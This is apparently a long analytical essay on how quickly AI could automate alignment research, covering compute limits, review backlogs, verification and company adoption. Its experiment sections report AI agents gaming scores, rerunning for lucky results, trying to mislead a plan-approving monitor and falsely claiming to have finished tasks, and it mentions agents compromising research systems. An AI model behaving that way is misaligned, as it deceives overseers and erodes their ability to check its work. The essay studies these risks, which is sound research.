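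The same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments are good enough. The data are also poor. The only figure for how OpenAI split its compute between research and training covered 2024 and came from a press report, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) converts such estimates into a maximum speed for AI software progress when computing power stays fixed and the supply of AI researchers is unlimited. If labour and compute have equal weight, the limit is:

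maximum speed, as a multiple of today's = 2^(−1 ÷ ρ)

The parameter ρ is negative when compute is a bottleneck, and it gets closer to zero as the bottleneck weakens. Estimates from other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which gives limits of roughly 2 to 100 times today's pace. The estimate for US manufacturing is about −0.4, which gives a limit of six times today's pace. Whitfill and Wu's estimate for near-frontier experiments would mean no speedup.

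Forethought considers limits below ten implausible and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which would allow progress to go at least 32 times as fast as today. One of its reasons is that better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips. It also points out that the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments over the previous decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet progress didn't slow down. This is a fairly strong objection to the idea that only large experiments matter. The estimates from elsewhere in the economy also describe the effect of adding workers, and don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster. Despite these arguments, Forethought gave only a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

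More recent experiments have directly studied AI models doing research. *TasteVal* (2026) compares settings in which Claude Opus 5.0 did different amounts of thinking around its experiments. In the most demanding setting, the model had to generate at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. The more it thought, the more progress it made per unit of experimental compute, which supports the view that thinking can partly replace experiments. However, the most demanding setting cost 42% more in total than using the newer Opus 5.5.

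In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), faster chips didn't improve AI agents' research. When the agents repeated eight projects on Nvidia H100s instead of weaker A6000s, their score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. Poor experimental design limited the agents. This result probably won't carry over to the human-level period, when AI will by definition design experiments about as well as good researchers do and a shortage of chips is more likely to limit progress.

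For alignment, a lot depends on whether findings from small models hold for large ones. In one case they didn't, when Anthropic failed to transfer its agents' best weak-to-strong method to Claude Sonnet 4. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider the general evidence on compute mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and further research might improve this. Alignment has an added difficulty because some of the behaviour that matters, such as an AI's ability to tell that it is being tested, may not appear in small models at all.

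Shortages of compute slow capabilities research as well. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) modelled how human labour, data and computing power could each hold back AI that improves AI. They calculated that each one-point gain on an index of AI capability had recently raised research productivity by about 9%, but that the increase would need to be about 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They stress that the calculation is rough and that the 9% figure has been rising.

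### Training runs

Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most significant of the steps in AI research that take a long time no matter how many staff work on them. Runs can currently last three months or more, and there is no direct evidence on how much they would slow automated research. In 2025 Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months are inefficient, because a company could get a better model by starting later with better chips and algorithms. If that trend continues, training times would reach nine months around 2027.

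A company can shorten a training run by using more chips, but only up to a point, because some calculations need the results of earlier ones. Beyond that point, as Trammell points out, extra chips allow more runs side by side, but shortening each run takes advances such as faster chips. If better algorithms make training twice as efficient, a company can train either a better model in the same time or an equally good one in about half the time.

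Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* (2025) estimates how much retraining slows AI that improves itself. If software must double in quality five times before the pace of progress doubles, allowing for retraining raises the number to six, because one doubling's worth of efficiency goes into shortening the training runs. Acceleration then takes about 20% longer, which is surprisingly little.

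The delay is much larger if full automation arrives suddenly, before companies have had time to shorten their training runs. In one of Forethought's simulations, progress that would take five months without retraining takes 16 months when the initial run lasts 100 days, and ten months when it lasts 30. Forethought concludes that, unless the assumptions are very extreme, the process lasts more than ten months with the longer initial run and more than seven with the shorter. Under the most extreme assumptions in its tables, it takes 4.6 and 3.2 months, respectively. Forethought doesn't count improvements that need no new run, such as better ways of using a finished model. Chan and colleagues also mention these improvements and say it is unclear how far they can go.

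Long training runs are less of a problem for alignment than they first appear, because they also delay the more capable model, which can't be dangerous before it exists. A three-month run delays any test that needs the new model by three months, but researchers can study the current model in the meantime. Only extra runs set alignment back relative to capabilities, such as when a company finds a fault and trains the model again.

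The number of extra training runs alignment will need depends on where the faults lie. Developers can fix many faults after a model's main training, as in Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4.8. If such methods are enough, researchers can try many of them in a month. If the fault lies in the architecture or in what the model learned during its main training, each attempt may take three months, and a company whose competitors don't repeat their runs has time for only as many attempts as fit within its lead.

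## Checking the work

Someone has to decide whether an attempt worked, even if it took half an hour instead of three months. AI cuts the time needed to produce a result far more than the time a person needs to understand one. A reviewer has to follow the argument, look for mistakes in the code, check whether the experiment measured what its author thinks it did, and work out what the result implies for other models.

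### A backlog of results

Suppose a company has 50 reviewers who each do 16 careful reviews a month, or one every ten working hours, for a total of 800. If the company's AI researchers produce 10,000 results a month, reviewing one month's output would take twelve and a half months. After six months of research, the reviewers would have more than five years of work left. Keeping up would take 625 reviewers, and alignment is a young field with few experts.

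The figure of 10,000 is reasonable, since five AI agents working on one problem produced about 150 methods in roughly two days in the second experiment described below.

Reviewers could check a random sample instead. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 results have a serious flaw. A sample of 800 would contain about eight of them, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate, but the other 92 would stay in use. That may be acceptable when no single result matters much, but less so when the case for deploying the next model depends on a handful of them. If any one of five particular flaws would invalidate that case, the sample has only about a one in three chance of including any of them. Sampling also relies on reviewers recognising the flaws. If they miss half, they will find four and estimate the error rate at half its true level.

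AI reviewers can read everything. Suppose one flags 500 results, and people review all of those and spend their other 300 reviews on a random sample of the 9,500 it passed. This is a weak test of the AI reviewer. Even if it had missed half of the 100 flaws, the human sample would have about a one in five chance of containing none of the missed flaws. The company would need some other reason to trust the AI reviewer, such as a good record of catching flaws that people had planted. The company would also be assuming that the AI reviewer doesn't share the blind spots of the AI that did the research, which is doubtful if both are copies of one model.

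Planted flaws could test the human reviewers too. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a post about how to tell whether automated alignment will fail, describes a proposal to give safety researchers faulty AI outputs without warning and see whether they notice. People who miss fairly simple flaws will probably miss subtle ones. But the post says the proposal mostly doesn't work in its current form, so the share of flaws that expert reviewers would miss is still a guess.

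### Judging the output and judging the process

Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can study its claims, or ask who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation, and says most real evaluation mixes the two. For example, an employer's code review might catch honest mistakes but not bugs a programmer hid on purpose. The review is still good enough if the employer has independent reasons to think the programmer isn't hiding any.

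AI research may need stricter review than human research of the same quality. Researchers usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to find the right answer, not just to please the reviewer. They have much less such evidence about an AI, so they have to rely more on checking the output itself, which takes longer. Alignment researchers often disagree even about which human work is good.

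AI can help people judge outputs, an approach called scalable oversight. For example, two AIs can argue for and against a claim while a person judges the debate, or an AI can split a hard question into easier ones. Carlsmith doubts that this can extend human judgement indefinitely. A large team of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, however well an AI divided up the task. But human-level alignment research should be much easier to evaluate than superhuman research, and the plan needs only human-level work at first.

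People can get evidence about the process by studying how a model behaves and by looking inside it. Suppose they can mark physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three. They can train a model on level one and see whether it does well on level two, which gives them some evidence of how it would do on level three. This kind of evidence could save a great deal of reviewing, because people who have established that a model does honest, competent work on a certain type of problem don't have to check every result it produces. But they would have to repeat the study for each new model, and they would learn little from it about a model that was deliberately misleading them.

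Carlsmith expects research in some fields to be much harder to evaluate than in others. Some research aims to improve a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, and anyone can see whether the number improved. In physics or biology, people also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what it means, but they keep correcting their judgments with new data. Mathematicians run few experiments but can check proofs very reliably. In philosophy, or in forecasting the distant future, people can mostly only think and argue, and they continue to disagree. The difficulty depends on how people can check the work, not on how original it is. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

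Most empirical alignment research resembles physics or biology, and in some ways it is easier. Researchers can examine a model's behaviour and internals as often as they like, and the experiments run at computer speed, so Carlsmith would start with this research, along with work that people can check by formal methods. AI could then run huge numbers of experiments on evaluation itself. For instance, developers might keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and test whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI able to do all alignment research without first making major conceptual advances that can be judged only by argument.

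### Fast checking in mathematics

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself, and Claude constructed one that doesn't. Antipov (2026) reported in a Russian news article, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, that the proof was five pages long and had passed a machine check. Anthropic also released a version in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof.

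Outsiders could repeat the check within days. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (December 6, 2026), Go Check Yourself reports that an independent rebuild of the proof passed three proof checkers. The audit also examined whether the formal statement matches the question mathematicians had asked, which a proof checker can't settle. The open problem was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class, and a proof of one of those would have passed the same checkers without settling the problem.

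The length of a formal proof hardly matters to the people relying on it, because they don't need to read it if the checker accepts it and the theorem at the end is the right one. In *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that Claude had converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, a job that people had expected to take years.

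AI could almost without limit speed up alignment work that takes this form, but little of it does. In the invariant subspace case, people could confirm fairly quickly that the formal statement was right, whereas most of the problem in alignment is finding the right statement.

### What AI agents have done in alignment research

A test score is less reliable than a proof checker's result, but researchers can get it just as quickly. Anthropic picked weak-to-strong supervision for its nine-agent experiment because success can be measured with one number. The agents had to train a model with 4 billion parameters to judge which chat replies people prefer, using labels from a teacher model about an eighth of its size. The agents never saw the correct answers. They sent the model's predictions to a separate server, which returned only a score. The whole experiment cost about $18,000.

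The agents still found ways to cheat, and Wen and colleagues had predicted none of them. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and used that instead of the teacher. On a coding task, an agent ran the programs it was supposed to judge. Agents also changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to find the hidden answer. They retrained from many random starting points and kept the run that scored best by luck. When the researchers blocked one trick, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very tight, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic detected and disqualified the cheating entries.

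The agents' best method from the chat task also worked on new data, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about double the score of the best human-tuned method. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. The method that failed to help Claude Sonnet 4 had scored 0.78 on the original task, according to the full report, although Anthropic described it as the agents' most effective. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

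Checking did not slow this project down. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. This is evidence against the assumption that checking must take longer than producing, at least while the ideas remain simple. Wen and colleagues expect agents to produce ideas that are harder to verify if training rewards only results, and suggest also training them to make their work understandable.

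In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small models, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips, while the human researchers in the comparison were paid $150 an hour.

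Those researchers were 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. They had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while ideas from six researchers averaged 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The human researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy scores.

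The agents produced more methods than people could check by rerunning them, so Chen and colleagues built much of the checking into the process. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and it couldn't change the paper once results came in. One AI monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the code did what the paper described. The researchers also held back a benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The leading methods improved results on that benchmark for all ten faults, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

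Another monitor looked for cheating after the runs and confirmed it for 39 of 1,601 methods. Most of the agents responsible had just rerun the same model hoping for a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the monitor that approved their plans. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its fault. This is encouraging, but the monitor that found the cheating relied heavily on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, which future models may not do.

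One of Chen and colleagues' automatic checks was meant to reject any method that significantly harmed the model's general abilities, but it used so few test questions that it would reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. It passed all ten reported methods, even though scores for following instructions fell with every one, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Chen and colleagues explain this in an appendix, but a reader who saw only that every method passed could easily think the models had lost nothing.

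Behavioural tests are also weaker evidence when models can tell they are being tested. When Chen and colleagues ran trials on larger models, they rejected methods that increased this awareness.

Checking was fast in both experiments partly because the tests were short. Chen and colleagues warn that harder faults may appear only when an agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to detect them reliably. Some faults have no benchmark because they are new or were too rare in weaker models for anyone to build one. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, even with excellent AI researchers.

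### How honest AI researchers could reach a wrong conclusion

Chen and colleagues chose measurable faults partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned about research that is harder for people to judge. Automated alignment could fail because a scheming AI sabotages it. It could also fail because nobody finds a solution, but then people would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues describe a worse outcome, in which AI researchers that are not scheming produce convincing work that leads people to wrongly believe a dangerous model is safe and deploy it.

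The argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success. People can judge some of these easily, such as whether a picture contains a bus. On others their judgement is systematically wrong, and alignment research depends on several of these. Researchers can't directly observe what they want to know, so they run honesty tests, look at the model's internals, or experiment on weaker models. They then have to judge how much they can infer from the results about the model they care about.

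Scientists in other fields make bad judgements too, but they usually get to correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and then relativity led them to give it up. Correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment it may come too late, because people might discover the mistake only after deploying the model.

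Bowkis and colleagues think people will find errors in AI research harder to spot than errors in human research. Training rewards AI for work that people approve of, so the errors that survive will tend to be those that people miss. Ajeya Cotra made a similar point in her interview with 80,000 Hours. If people train an AI by approving the white papers they like, it will become good at writing white papers they like, but it is much harder to train one to carry out the plans in them well.

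AI may also make mistakes that no human researcher would. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. Reviewers with thousands of results to check will be tempted to hurry. Later, the research may rest on concepts that people can't follow. If agents also design the measures of success, a flaw in one measure will affect all the work that uses it.

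Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks as evidence that models already do some of this. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. These results show that models will misrepresent their work under pressure, but not that expert reviewers would be fooled. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

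Even if every piece of research is sound, people can go wrong when they combine the pieces. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how models behave, namely that a model acts out one of the characters it learned from its training text. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose people start by thinking that scheming is as likely as not, and each paper doubles the odds against it. If the papers are independent, the odds end up at 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers show nothing:

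probability of scheming = (0.8 × 0.1%) + (0.2 × 50%) ≈ 10%

This is about a hundred times higher, even though none of the papers contains a mistake. In practice nobody would know the 20% figure, and people might not notice that the papers shared an assumption. Copies of one model tend to make the same errors, and human reviewers share biases too. The connections between papers can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

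Reading fewer papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but if an AI chooses the papers, people are trusting its judgement about what matters.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers must train AI to do these hard-to-judge tasks well the first time. One way is to train it on similar tasks that people can mark, and rely on the skill carrying over. But people can't confirm that the skill has carried over unless they can judge the harder task. The other is scalable oversight, but splitting up a safety assessment still leaves some pieces that need difficult judgements, and existing methods don't include a way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are linked.

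This is a strong argument that the failure is possible, but it gives no estimate of how likely it is. Human alignment research has the same weaknesses to some degree, and nobody has directly compared it with alignment research done by AI. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that would help, in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. Carlsmith's proposed experiments on evaluation might also reduce the problem before people have to rely on AI for the hardest judgements. The argument applies most to the final safety assessment, which has to be right before anyone deploys the next model, and least to work like that of Chen and colleagues, where a hidden benchmark can expose a bad method.

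### When human understanding sets the pace

Cotra described the resulting dilemma, in which people either slow the research down by checking everything all the time or hand AI the power to take over. She thinks a crucial step is finding an arrangement in which people can reasonably rely on what the AI produces, and she is fairly optimistic about getting useful work from early systems that people don't fully trust.

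The dilemma is milder when a proof checker or a well-protected benchmark can do most of the checking. People still have to check an AI's judgement about whether a body of evidence is enough, unless they already trust that AI.

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, think this limits how much a company gains from more capable AI. Once AI can do all the safety research, they expect that making it smarter would not speed the research up, because people would have to hold it back until they understood enough to be sure the work was correct. They think more capable AI would still help if the AI's ability turned out to be the real limit, or if people had very strong assurance that it wasn't scheming.

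Suppose that people at the invented company have to understand 2,000 results before each new model. The 50 reviewers would need two and a half months, whether the AI did the research in a year or a day. Reviewing for five generations of models would take a little over a year. Doubling the number of reviewers would halve that time, if the company could find them.

Better summaries might save more time. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having AI periodically produce a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. People could test these studies by checking whether a different AI, shown only the new studies, can predict the conclusions of the originals. If reviewers then had to understand 200 results instead of 2,000, each generation would take about a week. Nobody has shown that this works for safety assessments, and a summary could leave out a crucial result.

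Reviewing results as they appear, as Carlsmith suggests, also saves time, since research doesn't have to stop while people catch up. But the further behind the reviewers are, the more work the AI will have built on a flaw by the time they find it.

The need for checking could slow capabilities research too. In one online discussion of takeoff speeds, a participant doubted that developers would hand over nearly all AI research to systems whose work they still felt they had to review. Carlsmith finds this somewhat reassuring, because companies will have strong commercial reasons to work out how to evaluate such work. But capabilities researchers can use benchmarks and repeat a failed training run, while developers may not get a second attempt after a mistaken safety assessment. Checking will therefore probably slow alignment more than capabilities, unless developers hold back each new model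 until reviewers have finished, or hand over early and accept the risk of unchecked work.

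## How fast an organisation can put AI to work on alignment

A company could have a model capable of good alignment research for months before the model does much of it. Somebody has to notice what the model can do. Managers have to give it computing power, engineers have to connect it to the company's code, data and experiments, and reviewers need rules about which results to check. Leaders may also have to slow work on the next model so that alignment can keep up. Three months of delays would use up half of a six-month human-level period, but only an eighth of a two-year one.

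### What a company can prepare

Much of this work can start before the model exists.

| Step | Possible in advance | Has to wait for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the threshold | Choose alignment problems and record how well human researchers do on them | Try the model on the same problems |
| Assigning compute | Agree on alignment's share and on who may change it | Move the chips |
| Adapting tools and data | Connect weaker models to the company's code and experiments, and collect past results | Repair whatever stops working with the new model |
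| Setting review rules | Decide which results need a human reviewer, and recruit reviewers | Adjust the rules to the mistakes the model makes |
| Slowing other work | Agree on what evidence would trigger a slowdown | Judge the evidence and act on it |

In 2026 it was hard to tell how much AI was speeding up research. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, where its central estimate was just below two and it called a figure above two plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of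 July 15, nearly four months earlier, had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The acceleration surprised specialists too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. These thresholds concern AI research in general. A threshold for alignment research would be harder to judge, because people would have to assess the quality of conceptual work they already disagree about.

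An AI company can move compute between projects in days. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. OpenAI reports that other models took up about 85% of the difference, so total use hardly changed. The freed chips mostly went to other training and experiments, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that alignment research got a larger share.

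Changing tools took longer. When OpenAI discovered in July that agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down the service it used to run training and restored it with heavy restrictions. Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks, and teams had to rebuild their workflows. A company that gives AI agents new access for alignment work might face similar delays, unless it has already built a secure environment for them.

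That pause also shows that a company can slow its own work quickly once something has visibly gone wrong, but a slow loss of confidence in alignment may come without any visible failure. Companies could address this by agreeing on limits in advance, as Pachocki has proposed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this as a commitment not to cross each limit until the company can understand and monitor its models well enough.

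### How quickly AI companies have adopted their own models

When Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude was writing a low single-digit percentage of the code the company added to its systems. By May 2026 the share was over 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

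OpenAI's researchers changed their habits even faster. Before June 2026, the company's agents together worked fewer hours than its researchers, but by mid-August they worked about three times as many. The median researcher used agents only modestly in January, but by mid-August was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Adoption was therefore very uneven, even inside a company that builds the technology and doesn't have to pay those prices.

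Agents also remove some of the obstacles to their own adoption. OpenAI's staff report that agents are very good at diagnosing faults in internal research systems. Attendance fell in 2026 at the regular sessions several teams held to help researchers with their experiments, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements.

An automated Claude reviewer now also reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, since human engineers had missed them all, but a company would want a similar reviewer to catch a much larger share of bugs before relying on it for a safety assessment.

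Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as a way for the public to follow the extent to which AI builds its own successors. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work Claude led. It measures something closer to responsibility than to speed. If Claude did that 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the true speedup could be larger.

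### Why estimates of the speedup differ

Published estimates of uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a given kind of work, run from almost nothing to fourfold.

| Measurement | Who or what it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic survey about Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code | 1.25 times |
| Anthropic poll about Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 people on research teams | 4 times |
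| METR trial, begun August 2025 | 57 open-source developers | 1.04 to 1.2 times |
| METR assessment, October 2026 | Anthropic's models | Capabilities improving 1.9 times as fast |

The survey figures are respondents' own guesses. In the March poll, Anthropic asked staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on the sort of project they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The AI Futures Project counts seven months between this figure and the earlier 1.25, and notes that the two come from differently chosen groups and may use different kinds of average. The rise from 1.25 to 4 is therefore decent evidence that uplift grew, though it doesn't reliably show by how much.

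METR has doubts about such surveys in general. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) argued that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the small sample, the coarseness and framing of the questions, and its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

In its own trial, METR instead timed developers on tasks they had listed from their existing projects, and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for ten developers who had also taken part in an earlier trial, making them about 1.2 times as fast. For 47 new recruits, it cut the time by an estimated 4%, making them about 1.04 times as fast. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from no effect. In the earlier trial, from early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer.

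Developers undermined the random assignment that would normally make the trial more trustworthy than a survey. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR (2026) that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Other developers refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR also struggled to time developers who ran several agents at once, as many OpenAI researchers now do. It considers its figures a probable lower bound and very weak evidence about the size of the true effect.

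The groups also differ. METR's developers had a median of ten years' experience, mostly worked on code they already knew, and used the public tools of late 2025. Anthropic's staff had a newer model before the public did. So both results could be roughly right about the people they describe.

Code output alone doesn't establish how much AI speeds up research. By Amdahl's law, even instant coding would at most double the output of a researcher who spends half the week coding. If every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, the amount of useful code would also at most double. An eightfold rise in code therefore suggests that AI also speeds up the other half of the work, or that much of the extra code has little value. In a July note published by METR (2026), Kwa used similar reasoning to argue that Anthropic's researchers were plausibly more than twice as productive. He acknowledged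 that AI may write twice as much code as a person for the same function, and that some of it is low-value code nobody would have written before. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

Making researchers more productive also doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because experiments still need chips. Kwa guesses that Anthropic's overall research pace would double once its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that doubling the pace would take a multiple of around 5, and interprets an earlier Anthropic statement as implying about 40.

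METR's October assessment measures how quickly Anthropic's models improve on an index that combines many benchmarks, instead of asking people how productive they feel. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If AI is responsible for about 80% of the extra speed, as METR tentatively guesses, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is much closer to Kwa's and Redwood's guesses than to the figure of 40. But including models from all developers lowers the estimated acceleration from 1.9 to 1.4, so the evidence isn't strong.

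None of these figures measures uplift in alignment research. The index favours well-specified tasks, and METR's trial covered ordinary software. The figures are most relevant to the engineering side of empirical alignment research and provide very little evidence about conceptual work.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

A company can adopt AI quickly and still give little of it to alignment. OpenAI tried to prevent this by promising resources years ahead. In July 2023 it announced its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the effort. The team aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" (quoted in Lermen, 2026, *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*) and then run it on vast amounts of compute. OpenAI's target was to solve the core technical problems of aligning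 superintelligence within four years.

OpenAI's pledge was smaller than it sounded, because it was based on the company's compute in 2023 and didn't grow as the company did. If a company's compute triples every year, 20% of what it had in 2023 is less than 1% of what it has in 2026. It was also unclear how OpenAI would spread the pledged compute over the four years.

By most accounts, the team didn't get even this compute. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never gave it close to 20%. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then dissolved the team, about ten months after announcing it, and moved the remaining members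 into other research groups.

The team failed because it lacked priority within the company, not because the company was slow to adopt a capable model, since no model in 2023 could do most alignment research. The evidence comes largely from anonymous sources and a departing leader, and other companies may keep their promises better. Still, this is the clearest case so far of a company making the kind of commitment the plan needs, and the commitment lasted less than a year.

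### The research intern and the automated researcher

OpenAI's next targets were for AI research as a whole. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had reached the intern level, which would be on time.

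The company judged this by its own measurements and gave no pass mark, so outsiders can't say how clearly the system passed. Its post reports that agents' success rates generally rose from January to July on tasks of various lengths, although an AI classifier decided which attempts had succeeded. Agents also wrote more code, monitored more training runs and gave more technical help, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of their output. So the intern seems good at carrying out research that somebody else has designed.

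The difference between an intern and a researcher matters a lot for alignment, where choosing the question and interpreting the answer are much of the work. Anthropic has some evidence that its models are getting better at this kind of judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and had different models suggest what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, rated the model's suggestion above the human's choice 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025 and 64% for its best model of April 2026. This suggests that the gap in judgement between Claude and the researchers is shrinking. It doesn't show that Claude's judgement is better than theirs, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human had chosen badly.

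OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, about eight months after the Superalignment team was supposed to have solved the main alignment problems.

### How much of this reaches alignment

OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. The same agents can write the code, start the training runs and read the logs for both kinds of research, so most of the technical work of adopting them for one carries over to the other. How much AI labour alignment gets depends on how the company divides its staff and chips.

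Published figures don't show this division. OpenAI's usage data cover everyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Anthropic's 26% covers all its AI research and development. The closest figure is Anthropic's estimate that it spent roughly 6% of research compute on safety in one week of July, which includes much besides alignment. None of these figures gives the share of research staff who work on alignment. A small alignment team could limit adoption even if it had plenty of chips, because people have to set up the problems and judge the answers.

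Capabilities research can also use available labour more easily than alignment research can, because it has more benchmarks to work on. A capabilities team can put a thousand new agents to work on an existing benchmark, while an alignment team may first have to invent a measure. Lermen notes that on one test of real software repairs, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026.

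A company can reduce this disadvantage by preparing many alignment problems whose solutions can be scored reliably before the human-level period starts. However, these would mostly be empirical problems, and agents would reach the conceptual ones later.

### Tools or decisions

There is a good case that organisations now adopt AI too quickly for the delay to matter much. OpenAI's agents went from working less than its researchers to working three times as much in one summer, and METR found nothing obvious that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year, as Lorica reports. The companies' researchers are unusually willing to try new tools, and they don't have to wait for a supplier. By the time a model can do most alignment research, alignment teams will have spent years working with slightly weaker ones, so switching to the new model might take days.

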